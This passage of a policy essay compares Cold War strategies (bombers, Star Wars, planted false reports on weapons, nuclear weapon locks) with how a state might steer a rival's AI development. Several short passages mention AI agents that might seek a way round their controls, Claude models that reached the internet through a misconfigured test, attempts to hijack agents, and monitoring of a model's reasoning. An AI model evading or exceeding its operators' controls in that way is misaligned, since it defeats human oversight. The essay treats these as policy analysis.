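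Memory of 1941 doesn't fully explain Soviet air defences either. The early threat was real, and a government without that memory would still have wanted protection from it. Lepingwell cites an American war plan from 1948 that called for 133 atomic bombs in the first attack on the Soviet Union, followed over two years by another 200 atomic bombs and 250,000 tons of conventional bombs.

Another possibility is that the air defence service kept itself going after missiles had made it less useful. Lepingwell tested this by following the service's dealings with the General Staff, which planned for the armed forces as a whole. The service promoted its own interests and sometimes exaggerated its abilities, but it usually failed to change policy. Its persistence reversed a General Staff decision in only one case. Lepingwell concluded that the air defences had broadly responded to outside threats,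 while the service's habits mainly affected how well it carried out its orders. This makes simple bureaucratic inertia a poor explanation for the spending, though he had to reconstruct many of the arguments from military journals because of Soviet secrecy.

Lepingwell also attributed the spending partly to the General Staff's plans for a long war in Europe without nuclear weapons. It needed aircraft and missiles to protect the railways that would carry Soviet troops through Poland and Czechoslovakia. This gave the Soviet Union a reason to keep investing in air defence after its 1972 treaty with the United States limited missile defences. The treaty had seemed to make air defence against nuclear bombers pointless, since missiles could destroy whatever it saved. Quinlivan adds that conventional air defence was easier than stopping a nuclear attack, because shooting down 10 per cent of the attackers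 could probably make a conventional bombing campaign unsustainable. He considered the conventional mission a dominant influence on the air defence service's equipment by the 1980s. The Soviet Union had also stationed about 350 interceptors, roughly one in six of its total, along the border with China.

Balzer could reply that the American strategy exploited the Soviet fear of air attack. A strategy can work by encouraging a rival's existing habit, as Marshall and Schlesinger intended. But then the United States can take credit only for the extra spending it caused. If the Soviet Union spent 15 of every 100 roubles on air defence and would have spent 12 without the bombers, the bombers account for only 3 roubles. No one has yet found archival evidence of how much it would have spent without them.

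Even if the bombers drew a good deal of Soviet money into air defence, that money doesn't seem to have come from the most threatening Soviet forces. By 1975, according to Balzer, the Soviet Union had 1,572 intercontinental missiles on land and 815 on submarines, while the United States had stopped at 1,054 and 656. The Soviet air defence service and missile forces grew together for much of this time. The missile forces might have grown even faster if Soviet planners had neglected air defence, but the money may instead have come from civilian spending, in which case air defence made the Soviet Union poorer without making its nuclear forces less dangerous.

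Air defences could also be dangerous in peacetime. In 1978 a Soviet fighter fired on and damaged a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace. Lepingwell found that the Soviet air defence service replaced some commanders and demanded greater readiness in response, but apparently did not change its rules for opening fire. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down another Korean airliner, killing everyone aboard. A rival that spends on defence may build forces that are less useful for attack but still prone to fatal mistakes.

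### Submarines and the Maritime Strategy

Under its Maritime Strategy, developed in the early 1980s, the US Navy planned to send aircraft carriers and submarines toward the Soviet coast early in a war and to hunt the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. If the Soviet navy had to protect those submarines, it would have fewer vessels to attack the convoys carrying American troops and supplies to Europe.

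Weinberger claimed success for a broader American effort to find and destroy submarines. The United States had advantages in manufacturing, underwater acoustics and processing sound signals, as well as bases close to Soviet waters. According to Ekman, Weinberger believed that further investment in these strengths had led the Soviet Union to make "disproportionate expenditures" to protect its submarines. The Soviet Union also designed its surface fleet mainly to defend the seas near its coast rather than to threaten the United States from a distance.

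However, the Soviet navy had long been a defensive force. The Strategy Bridge article attributes this to geography and to the navy's low standing in a country whose leaders worried most about invasion by land. It adds that heavy spending on air defence had left the navy without the forces to fight far from home. If so, the bomber strategy may have done as much to keep the Soviet fleet near its bases as anything the US Navy did, though the two strategies can't both be given full credit.

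New missiles gave the Soviet navy another reason to stay close to home. In the 1970s it began to deploy submarine missiles that could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet Union, such as the Barents Sea. Its missile submarines no longer had to pass American and allied forces on the way to the open Atlantic, and its other ships could protect them more easily. Before the US Navy completed the Maritime Strategy, American analysts had begun to infer from Soviet naval writings that the Soviets planned to keep these submarines in nearby waters and defend them there, and the strategy's planners took this into account.

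The Maritime Strategy can't have started the Soviet practice, because it came later, but it might have made the Soviet navy keep more ships at home or keep them there longer. Weinberger's claim about submarine hunting is harder to dismiss on timing alone. The United States had been tracking Soviet submarines for decades, and the danger to them may have been one reason Soviet designers wanted longer-range missiles. But longer range would have been useful even against a less capable US Navy.

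To test the stronger claim, historians would need Soviet naval plans and budgets from before and after the early 1980s, with the reasons for any changes. Weinberger's statement is a poor substitute because he championed competitive strategies and had an incentive to report that they worked. It also includes no Soviet cost to compare with the price of the American ships, submarines and listening equipment, many of which the United States would have wanted anyway to protect its convoys.

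Keeping the Soviet navy at home would have helped NATO in a conventional war, but it didn't reduce the number of Soviet nuclear missiles at sea. Threatening Soviet missile submarines to keep the navy there was also dangerous. A Soviet leader who was losing those submarines during a conventional war might have feared that the United States was preparing a nuclear attack, or decided to fire the remaining missiles before he lost them too. A strategy can produce the peacetime behaviour its planners want and still make a war more likely to become catastrophic.

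### Star Wars and the Soviet defence industry

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, often called Star Wars, which researched lasers, interceptors and other weapons, many of them for use in space. The United States spent roughly $30 billion on it over the next ten years. Reagan hoped to stop relying on the threat of mutual destruction to keep the peace. Some supporters also argued that the programme would make Soviet missiles a poor investment, or would draw the Soviet Union into a technological race it couldn't afford.

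Much of what we know about the Soviet response to Reagan's missile defence plan comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party official in charge of the defence industry. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig used them to reconstruct what the Soviet government approved and why. At first the government did very little. In the third quarter of 1983, the commission that oversaw military industry held about 20 meetings, and none dealt with anything connected to the plan.

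The defence industry was more interested. The Soviet Union had been working on lasers and anti-satellite weapons since the 1970s, with mixed results, and the American programme gave Soviet weapons designers a new argument for funding. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000, but the industry still proposed a programme to match the American one. Some political and military leaders feared that missile defences would be destabilising, but they had no workable alternative.

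On 15 July 1985 the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two large programmes, one for ground-based missile defences and the other for weapons in space. They were meant to give the country the technical basis for a layered missile defence by 1995, without committing it to build one. Most of the projects already existed. The space programme included nearly every Soviet launch vehicle and satellite then under development, as well as the Mir space station. Podvig suggests that including them was a way for the industry to get more reliable access to resources.

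It is therefore hard to say how much of the July 1985 decision was a response to the United States. The plan for Skif, an orbital laser weapon, dated from 1976. The government redirected it in 1984, the year after Reagan's speech, but Podvig found no direct evidence that the speech was the reason. He thinks it more likely that Soviet officials wanted a payload for Energiya, a huge new rocket that was nearly ready. He thinks the American programme probably made it easier to win support for such projects.

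Skif's history also shows how quickly priorities changed. The 1985 decision required the industry to fly a test spacecraft as early as 1986, even though it would be little more than a mock-up. In October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik and failed to agree on limits to missile defence tests. Soviet leaders became more aware that their own space weapons could embarrass them in negotiations. In February 1987, officials cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The 80-ton spacecraft flew in May but failed to reach orbit, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

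Meanwhile the Soviet government had asked for a cheaper response. Two days after the Reykjavik meeting, the Politburo, the party's top committee, told the military and defence industry to speed up work on countermeasures. As a result, the government approved two more programmes in 1987.

| Programme | Approved | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-20 | July 1985 | Missile defence from the ground, including a system around Moscow | Slowed from 1987, but the Moscow system entered trial service in 1989 |
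| SK-1000 | July 1985 | Missile defence from space and anti-satellite weapons | Beam weapons apparently stopped in 1987, while some anti-satellite work continued |
| Protivodeystviye | August 1987 | Missiles that could get through an American defence | Remained a contingency plan |
| Kontseptsiya-R | 1987 | Attacks on the satellites of an American defence | One weapon entered service in 1991 and left it in 1993 |

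The countermeasures exploited weaknesses in any space-based defence. American weapons would have to hit a Soviet missile while its engines were burning, before it released its warheads. Soviet engineers could shorten that time with faster engines, or spin the missile so that a laser couldn't heat one spot for long. They also studied a large missile that would split early in flight into eight upper stages, so a defender who missed it at the start would face eight targets. Most of the projects used proven technology.

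The countermeasures were also expected to be cheap. Soviet planners estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000, the two programmes of 1985. These figures overstate the savings, because SK-1000 included rockets and satellites that the Soviet Union wanted for other purposes, and Kontseptsiya-R did not include the improved missiles. Podvig (2013) estimates more cautiously that countermeasures in general would have cost no more than 5 per cent as much as the Soviet counterpart to the American programme. Soviet cost estimates are unreliable, and nobody built the complete systems, but even if the estimates were badly wrong, the countermeasures would have been far cheaper than copying the American programme.

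Podvig found that the American programme prompted Soviet designers to start several projects to get missiles through an American defence, and did not persuade the Soviet Union that missiles were a bad investment. One project was a warhead that would glide through the atmosphere for most of its flight to avoid detection. The Soviet Union tested this vehicle twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to later American missile defence plans. The Soviet government never deployed most of the countermeasures, largely because it had designed them for use only if arms control failed or the United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Negotiations thus did more than the American programme to restrain these weapons.

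The American programme also made those negotiations harder. Gorbachev wanted to reduce nuclear weapons, but his defence industry insisted that the Soviet Union could not do so while the American programme continued. Podvig wrote in his 2013 article that when Gorbachev asked Reagan to limit the programme, he was in effect seeking American help to restrain the industry. Reagan refused. The industry kept using the American threat to defend its projects even after Soviet policy had changed. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to cancel an anti-satellite weapon, but the industry successfully argued that the country might need it to destroy American missile defence satellites or as a bargaining chip.

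Podvig's documents come from an official who worked with the defence industry, so they are better evidence of what the industry proposed than of what Gorbachev privately feared. Other sources suggest that some of the fear was real. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, argues that Soviet officials saw the American programme partly as an offensive weapon. An orbiting laser that could destroy a missile might also be able to start fires in a city or disable a command post, with almost no warning. Gorbachev raised this danger in a letter to Reagan in June 1985. American scientists who advised the State Department in 1986 agreed that such attacks were possible but thought nuclear weapons would be much more effective, and Reagan assured Gorbachev that he had no such purpose. But Gorbachev had already argued that each side had to judge a weapon by what it could do, so an assurance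 wouldn't be enough. A rival could similarly mistake a display of AI that repairs software flaws for a threat, since a system that can find flaws can also exploit them.

### Did Star Wars help end the Cold War?

Those who credit Star Wars with ending the rivalry argue that Gorbachev made peace because he knew the Soviet Union was too weak in electronics and computing to keep up. The Soviet Union had reached rough equality in nuclear missiles at great expense, and now the United States threatened to move the competition into an area where it was far ahead. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in offensive weapons in return for limits on the American programme. In December 1987 he signed a treaty to eliminate all land-based intermediate-range missiles, although Reagan had not accepted those limits.

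Lazzari (2008), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War*, treats the 1987 treaty as the end of the Cold War and asks what led Gorbachev to sign it. He concludes that Star Wars gave Gorbachev a strong incentive to negotiate but was a secondary factor. The growing economic crisis, Soviet domestic politics and other Western policies also mattered, and Gorbachev would probably have tried to end the rivalry even without Star Wars. Lazzari also partly accepts the view that Star Wars prolonged the Cold War by creating an obstacle in negotiations.

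The timing of the treaty can support either side. Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on limits to Star Wars in early 1987. He may have been giving in, but the change fits at least as well with growing confidence that Soviet missiles could get through an American defence. When Reagan said at their Washington meeting that he still intended to deploy one, Gorbachev replied, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work." He may have been trying to hide a defeat, but he also had good reason to mean it, because his government had approved detailed plans for countermeasures that summer. Westwick cautions that the change was less complete than it looked, since Soviet negotiators continued to tie limits on long-range missiles to Star Wars until 1989.

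Balzer gives more credit to other American weapons. In his account, accurate missiles in Europe and low-flying cruise missiles left the Soviet Union without an effective defence, and it signed the 1987 treaty "out of desperation". He quotes a Soviet planner who later admitted that Soviet air defences could not detect the new missiles. This is evidence that the weapons caused alarm, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to the treaty compared with the economic crisis or Gorbachev's wish to reduce nuclear weapons. If Balzer is right, Star Wars also had less influence on the Soviet decision to sign.

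The claim that Star Wars ruined the Soviet economy has much less support. The CIA (1987) judged that a limited response, such as buying more missiles and anti-satellite weapons, would have only a modest effect on Soviet military spending or the economy. Copying the American system would have been more expensive. The agency thought that launching it could raise Soviet spending on heavy rockets by 40 to 75 per cent. The Soviet Union largely avoided that cost. Podvig found that few of its projects were new and that most never went beyond research on paper. He also found that Soviet officials gave little prominence to the cost of military programmes until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about Star Wars.

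The agency's broader estimates show Soviet military spending roughly flat or growing slowly during much of the 1980s, which is also hard to reconcile with a ruinous new arms race. They cast doubt on the larger of Balzer's two figures for the cost of air defence too. But total spending could have stayed flat even if American pressure changed what the Soviet Union bought. The best evidence against such a change is Podvig's finding that the Soviet Union kept developing better missiles and treated missile defence as an addition to that work.

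Star Wars may still have affected Soviet policy in ways that wouldn't show up in budgets. A leader who already wanted reform could have used the fear of falling behind to argue for it, even if the countermeasures were cheap. However, Podvig found that the programme mostly strengthened officials who wanted to continue the arms race. It could have both worried Gorbachev and helped his opponents, and we can't tell from the documents which effect was larger.

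### Credit for what the rival already preferred

American planners wanted bombers for nuclear war, submarines to win a war at sea, and missile defence to protect American cities, so they could count any cost these imposed on the Soviet Union as a bonus. This made the strategies easier to justify, because the United States got something for its money even if the Soviet Union ignored the weapons. It also made the strategies difficult to judge, since officials who wanted a weapon for other reasons had an incentive to claim that it would hurt the Soviet Union too.

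The Soviet responses also followed what powerful Soviet people and institutions already wanted. Leaders who remembered 1941 bought air defences, naval commanders guarded their own coast, and missile designers built better missiles. According to Balzer, Kataev told interviewers in 1993 that the great missile build-up of earlier decades had come from "a kind of internal arms race" within the Soviet defence industry. American planners could predict such preferences better than a response to an unfamiliar threat. But the more predictable the response was, the more likely it is that much of it would have happened anyway.

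A planner can therefore be most confident of success where the strategy has had the least effect. If China restricted its military AI agents a year after the United States demonstrated how to hijack such agents, American officials would be tempted to take credit for restrictions that Chinese commanders may have wanted for years out of distrust for any system that acts without orders.

An initiator could reduce this danger by recording, before it acts, what it expects its rival to do if nothing changes. It could then compare the rival's later choices with the forecast, and with the rival's choices in areas where the initiator applied no pressure. In the Soviet case, American analysts could have forecast air defence spending with and without the B-1, and checked whether the Soviet Union spent less after McNamara cut back the B-1's predecessor. The comparison would still be rough, because governments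 change course for many reasons. But without a forecast, officials can fit almost any response to their strategy, by saying that the bombers worked if the Soviet Union buys air defences and that they will get through if it doesn't.

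## Cases in which a rival's technology became more dangerous or safer

American planners who kept the bombers or promoted missile defence wanted the Soviet Union to waste money or lose a military advantage, and cared less about how safely it handled the weapons it bought. Two other American policies are closer to the AI question. In one, American double agents fed Moscow false reports about chemical and biological weapons, and may have encouraged a very dangerous Soviet programme. In the other, American officials explained to the Soviet Union how to prevent unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons.

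### False reports about American weapons

In 1959 the FBI arranged for a US Army sergeant named Joseph Cassidy to meet a Soviet naval attaché, hoping that the Soviets would recruit him. They did, and for the next two decades Cassidy passed them material that the US government had chosen, some of it false. According to an account of a Princeton conference, quoted by Ramsay in *Cold War Stories*, the false material was meant to convince Moscow that the United States had a large chemical weapons programme and to lead Soviet chemists into fruitless research.

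The second aim is wasteful channeling. But to get Soviet chemists to follow a false trail, the Americans had to make nerve gas look like a promising field in which the Soviet Union was behind. That also gave the Soviets a reason to spend more on nerve gas in general. According to Penguin Random House's description of *Cassidy's Run* (2000), David Wise's book on the case, the ploy "could have spurred Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas". The risk was there from the start, though nobody can confirm without Soviet records whether it came true.

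Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the FBI and the Army extended the deception to biological weapons from 1965. The United States did have such weapons then, and the aim was to mislead the Soviets about the details. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012) gives an example in which the Soviets had observed an American test in the Pacific, and a double agent gave them a false account of what the Americans had tested.

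On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The US government's false messages to Soviet intelligence continued, now claiming that the programme was carrying on in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, Leitenberg says, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. By then it was too late to take them back because, as Wellerstein points out, Moscow would hardly have believed an American statement that some of the intelligence it had received was invented.

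At the end of 1971 the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, which eventually had 40 to 50 facilities. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and was violating it from the day it came into force in 1975. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that false reports planted by American intelligence may have led Soviet leaders to believe that the United States was cheating, and so encouraged them to cheat too. One channel for these reports was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked for the Americans.

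### How much difference the deception made

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas tested this argument most thoroughly, spending more than a decade on a history of the Soviet programme and interviewing scientists who had worked in it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, their 2012 book called the deception "a horrendous mistake" and suggested that it may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their stronger judgment that the false belief "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax.

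Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior weapons scientists. The Central Committee documents he had obtained never mentioned the false reports, and Soviet intelligence had apparently never found a place in the United States where the supposed programme could be. The two judgments are compatible, because false reports could have enlarged the anthrax work without being the reason for the whole programme.

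The lack of any mention in the documents is weak evidence, because they date from 1986 to 1992, about fifteen years or more after the decision, and the records from the time are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds that even managers on the programme's civilian side were not cleared to know why their leaders had approved it. He places the decision between 1969 and 1971, so some of the false messages may have arrived after it.

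A better reason to doubt Garthoff's argument is that powerful people in the Soviet Union wanted the programme anyway. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind after decades of political persecution, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, was looking for money to revive it. A remark attributed to him, that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but fully support one weapon, may be apocryphal. But most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential person behind the programme.

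Ovchinnikov's main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Smirnov's critics in the Defence Ministry thought the programme was achieving little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Zilinskas also suggests that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, may have welcomed a large secret military programme because it would reassure colleagues who disliked his better relations with the United States. The Soviets may also have been motivated by knowing they were far behind when the United States stopped its programme in 1969. In an interview for PBS's *Plague War*, the biologist Matthew Meselson cited Russia's own 1992 declaration as evidence that they knew this.

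Soviet officials also had reasons for suspicion unrelated to double agents. In 1970 a US Army journal published an article speculating about future biological weapons. A similar article in a Soviet journal would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Soviet officers probably assumed the same about the American article. When the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons site in August 1972, the Americans had barely begun turning it into a cancer laboratory, and he complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had destroyed its biological weapons in front of reporters, but this apparently did not convince him either.

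A false report could therefore change minds only to a limited extent, which depended on what each official already believed. To take invented numbers, suppose a report is five times as likely to arrive if the United States is cheating as if it isn't. A general who already thought cheating 90 per cent likely would raise his estimate to about 98 per cent, which would hardly alter his plans. A general who thought the chances were even would raise his to 83 per cent. The deception could thus have done the most harm among officials inclined to believe Nixon. Smirnov needed to win over doubters, and Zilinskas thinks that reports of a secret American programme would have helped him. But Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to get funding for favoured projects, so Smirnov might have had such reports even without the American deception.

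Garthoff is probably right that the deception made things somewhat worse, but there is little reason to think that it caused the programme. Even if its contribution was small, the harm far outweighed any benefit, because after 1969 the United States had no biological weapons programme for the deception to protect. An intelligence service could repeat the mistake with AI by pretending that its country was secretly building uncontrolled agents while its diplomats promised restraint. The rival's laboratories would have scientists like Ovchinnikov who already wanted to build such agents, and the deception would give them a reason that generals would accept.

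Stopping the Soviet programme later proved much harder for the United States than alarming the people behind it had been. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times to close it, without success. Funding eventually helped. Leitenberg reports that American and European programmes to convert the nominally civilian facilities gave foreigners access to them and assurance that the work there was legitimate. The Defence Ministry's three main laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

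### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon so that a thief or disobedient officer cannot arm it without the code. The lock does not increase the weapon's explosive power or accuracy. American officials wanted such locks partly because the United States kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, where a single American sentry might be all that stopped a foreign pilot from taking off in a nuclear-armed aircraft. President John Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962.

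Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, because a bomb launched by a rogue Soviet officer could kill as many Americans as one launched on orders. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described American precautions of this kind in a public speech at an arms control conference. American scientists also explained to Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings what the locks did and why a government would want them, but kept the designs secret.

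The Soviet Union later built its own locks. We don't know how much the information from the Americans sped this up. Soviet leaders had always worried about losing control of their armed forces, and they stored many warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, so locks gave them a new way to keep control.

The lock met more resistance from the American armed forces, who feared that a missing code would leave a weapon useless in a war. The US Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles. Bruce Blair, a former Air Force launch officer, claimed that his superiors had set the launch codes for Minuteman missiles to all zeros so that nothing would delay a launch, though the Air Force has denied it. Giving a rival a lock therefore doesn't guarantee that its officers will use it, and the initiator's own officers may set a bad example.

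### Why the United States helped some rivals and refused others

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some countries and withheld it from others. He compares the Soviet Union in the 1960s with Russia after the Cold War, China in the 1990s and Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. American officials worried about accidents and theft in all four cases, so worry alone can't explain the difference. Hostility can't explain it either, since the Soviet Union received help in the 1960s, when it was the most dangerous rival of the four.

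Ding argues that the help another country needs depends on how complex the technology is. With a simple technology, such as the early locks, the other country's engineers can develop it themselves once they know that it exists and what it is for. Later systems were more closely tied to the weapon's design, so a written description wasn't enough. Engineers from the two countries had to work together, pass on skills that nobody had written down, and judge how much they could reveal without exposing the weapon itself. That took long relationships between scientists whom both governments trusted.

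American and Russian weapons scientists built working relationships in the 1990s. The directors of the main laboratories visited each other's sites soon after the Soviet collapse, and in 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange information on warhead safety and security. The United States also supplied Russia with equipment for moving warheads and guarding nuclear material.

China lost a similar opportunity to get American help with nuclear safety. Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes China in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* as a latecomer to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety that was "eager to learn". But when Chinese specialists asked for help with locks for nuclear weapons, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. Exchanges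 between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid accusations that China had stolen American nuclear secrets.

Pakistan received training and equipment for guarding its nuclear sites, but not the American locks. Its officials feared that the locks might contain a hidden way to disable the weapons. American officials also worried that supplying them might break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars the United States from helping a country like Pakistan make nuclear weapons.

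Ding's explanation fits these cases well, but there are only four of them and they differ in other ways. Russia, for example, was poor, much weaker than before and on better terms with the United States than it had been for decades. Friendships between scientists may have made the help possible, or good relations between governments may have led to both the friendships and the help. The Chinese case suggests that relations between governments matter at least as much as those between scientists, since a political scandal ended the scientists' relations there.

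### Whether safer weapons make governments bolder

A government that trusts the locks on its weapons may keep more weapons ready for use, or send them to commanders nearer the front. Help with the locks could then increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Using game theory to study risky technology, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe likewise found that safety improvements can cancel their own benefit.

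A lock can make unauthorised use less likely even if the government responds by deploying more weapons. If the lock prevents nine out of ten unauthorised uses and the government deploys three times as many weapons, unauthorised use is still 70 per cent less likely than before. Deploying ten times as many would cancel the benefit. But the lock would not prevent a launch that the government orders, and more weapons near the front could make such a launch more likely in a crisis. This argument therefore holds only if accidents and disobedience are a large part of the danger.

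The effect of a lock also depends on what protection it replaces. By 1962 the Soviet Union was already deploying nuclear weapons in large numbers, so locks probably made safer the weapons it would have deployed anyway. A country that stores its warheads away from its missiles already has strong protection against unauthorised use. If locks gave it the confidence to mount the warheads on the missiles, it could end up less safe. An initiator considering giving away a method for controlling AI agents should likewise ask whether the rival already uses agents widely or is holding back because it can't control them.

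### Secrecy, interest and checking

The cases differ in how much each side hid, what the rival wanted for itself, and what the initiator could find out afterwards.

| Case | Secrecy | The rival's own interest | What the initiator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports on biological weapons | Hidden even from the CIA | Ovchinnikov and Smirnov wanted a bigger programme | Very little before a scientist defected in 1989 |
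| Soviet weapon locks, 1960s | A public speech, but no designs | Leaders wanted control over their officers | Very little |
| Russian warhead safety, 1990s | Agreed exchanges, with weapon designs protected | Russia feared theft and needed money | Equipment delivered and some sites |
| Conversion of former Soviet biological facilities | An open programme | Scientists needed civilian work | Civilian sites, but not the military laboratories |
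| Chinese weapon locks, 1990s | Americans refused, to protect designs | Chinese specialists asked for help | Nothing, since there was no transfer |
| Pakistani nuclear security, 2000s | Pakistan hid its sites and weapons | Pakistan wanted security but feared a hidden switch | Little |

The United States could see very little of what happened in either of the first two cases, yet one went badly and the other apparently went well. The rival's interests explain most of the difference. Soviet leaders had no reason to fake a lock that protected them from their own officers, so American officials did not need to inspect it. With biological weapons, the false reports gave ambitious men an argument for what they already wanted, and the Americans had no way to notice. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas describing American intelligence on the Soviet programme in the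 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". A state that can't check the result should therefore choose a measure that its rival would want to carry out properly.

Secrecy did harm in two ways. So few officials knew about the deception that nobody responsible for biological weapons policy could object when Nixon's announcement made the deception dangerous. In the Chinese and Pakistani cases, secrecy about weapons made it hard to give useful help and even harder to accept it. McNaughton's speech avoided both problems because anyone could read it and it contained nothing the Pentagon needed to hide.

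### How much AI safety methods resemble a lock

Some methods for controlling AI are much like the early locks. A government can require two officers to approve an agent's action with separate keys, restrict which networks the agent can reach, or install a switch that cuts power to a data centre. A rival's engineers could build these from a general description, so an initiator could share them in a speech. The engineers could then test them by trying to get an action through without approval. They have probably thought of most of these controls already, so the useful thing to share might be an honest account of how such controls have failed.

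The comparison fails because an AI agent, unlike a bomb, might look for a way round its lock. It might also use a path that its operators left open by mistake, as Claude models did when a misconfigured test connected them to the internet. Someone has to keep checking the lock as the agent improves, and a design that was safe when the initiator published it may be useless a year later.

Methods that change how a model is trained are more like the complex technologies in Ding's study. A rival that had only read about monitoring a model's written reasoning could easily spoil that reasoning by accident, as Google did, and not notice. To help the rival avoid this, researchers from both countries would have to compare training records, which their companies and governments treat as secrets. The initiator would also have to consider whether the shared work would make the rival's models more capable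 or show the rival how to attack the initiator's own models.

AI developers also cannot separate safety from usefulness as cleanly as the designers of the early bomb locks could. Locking a bomb does not make it more powerful, but training an agent to follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

If Ding is right, the United States and China can exchange simple controls even while relations are bad, but they could share training methods only if their researchers already knew and trusted each other. Those relationships take years to build and are easy to lose. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, in talks that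 nongovernmental groups help sustain.

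## Evidence on arms races, crises and preventive attack

Putting pressure on a rival's AI programme may frighten the rival, whereas withholding help leaves it where it was. A frightened government might spend more on AI of every kind, mistake a military exercise for an attack, or attack first. Most of the evidence on these dangers concerns older weapons, though researchers have begun to study how states might react to one another's AI.

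### When defence looks like attack

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is less severe when defending is easier than attacking, because each state can then protect itself without buying enough weapons to threaten its neighbours. It is also less severe when defensive weapons differ from offensive ones, because a state can then arm without alarming anyone. Russia, for example, built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours did. This made it harder for an invader to supply an army inside Russia, but also harder for Russia to supply one abroad.

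When attackers have the advantage, even a state that wants nothing from its neighbours may strike out of fear. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) sets out this standard argument but questions whether such an advantage always leaves states worse off. It isn't clear which side advanced AI will favour. James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), guesses that it will help defenders on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground in view of better sensors. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, see a strong advantage for the attacker in cyber attacks on power grids and other critical systems. A state that steers its rival by showing that it can hijack AI agents would be making a cyber threat, the kind likely to cause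 the most fear.

Defensive AI is also hard to tell from offensive AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems are nearly identical and are used throughout the economy, so an inspector who could tell them apart would also learn commercial and military secrets. A visit to a nuclear power station, by contrast, reveals little about a country's army. Vaynman and Volpe think governments could deliberately make military AI visibly different, for instance by running it on separate networks with distinct hardware. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

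Steering also depends on the difference between AI that people can control and AI that they can't. A fleet of attack drones that obeys every order is controllable, but a neighbour has good reason to fear it. A medical research agent may have a peaceful purpose and still escape its operators' control. So even if a rival could verify that the initiator had adopted safer AI, it might conclude only that the initiator's weapons had become more dependable.

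Even so, some ways of steering are less alarming than others. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues collection, points out that most measures for protecting a country's AI industry give it little power to attack anyone. The same is probably true of repairing software flaws in hospitals and power grids, but a demonstrated ability to hijack foreign AI agents could be used to attack.

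### Arms races and wars since 1816

Political scientists have tried to measure how often arms races end in war. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates, so the result would be high only if both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 escalated to war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

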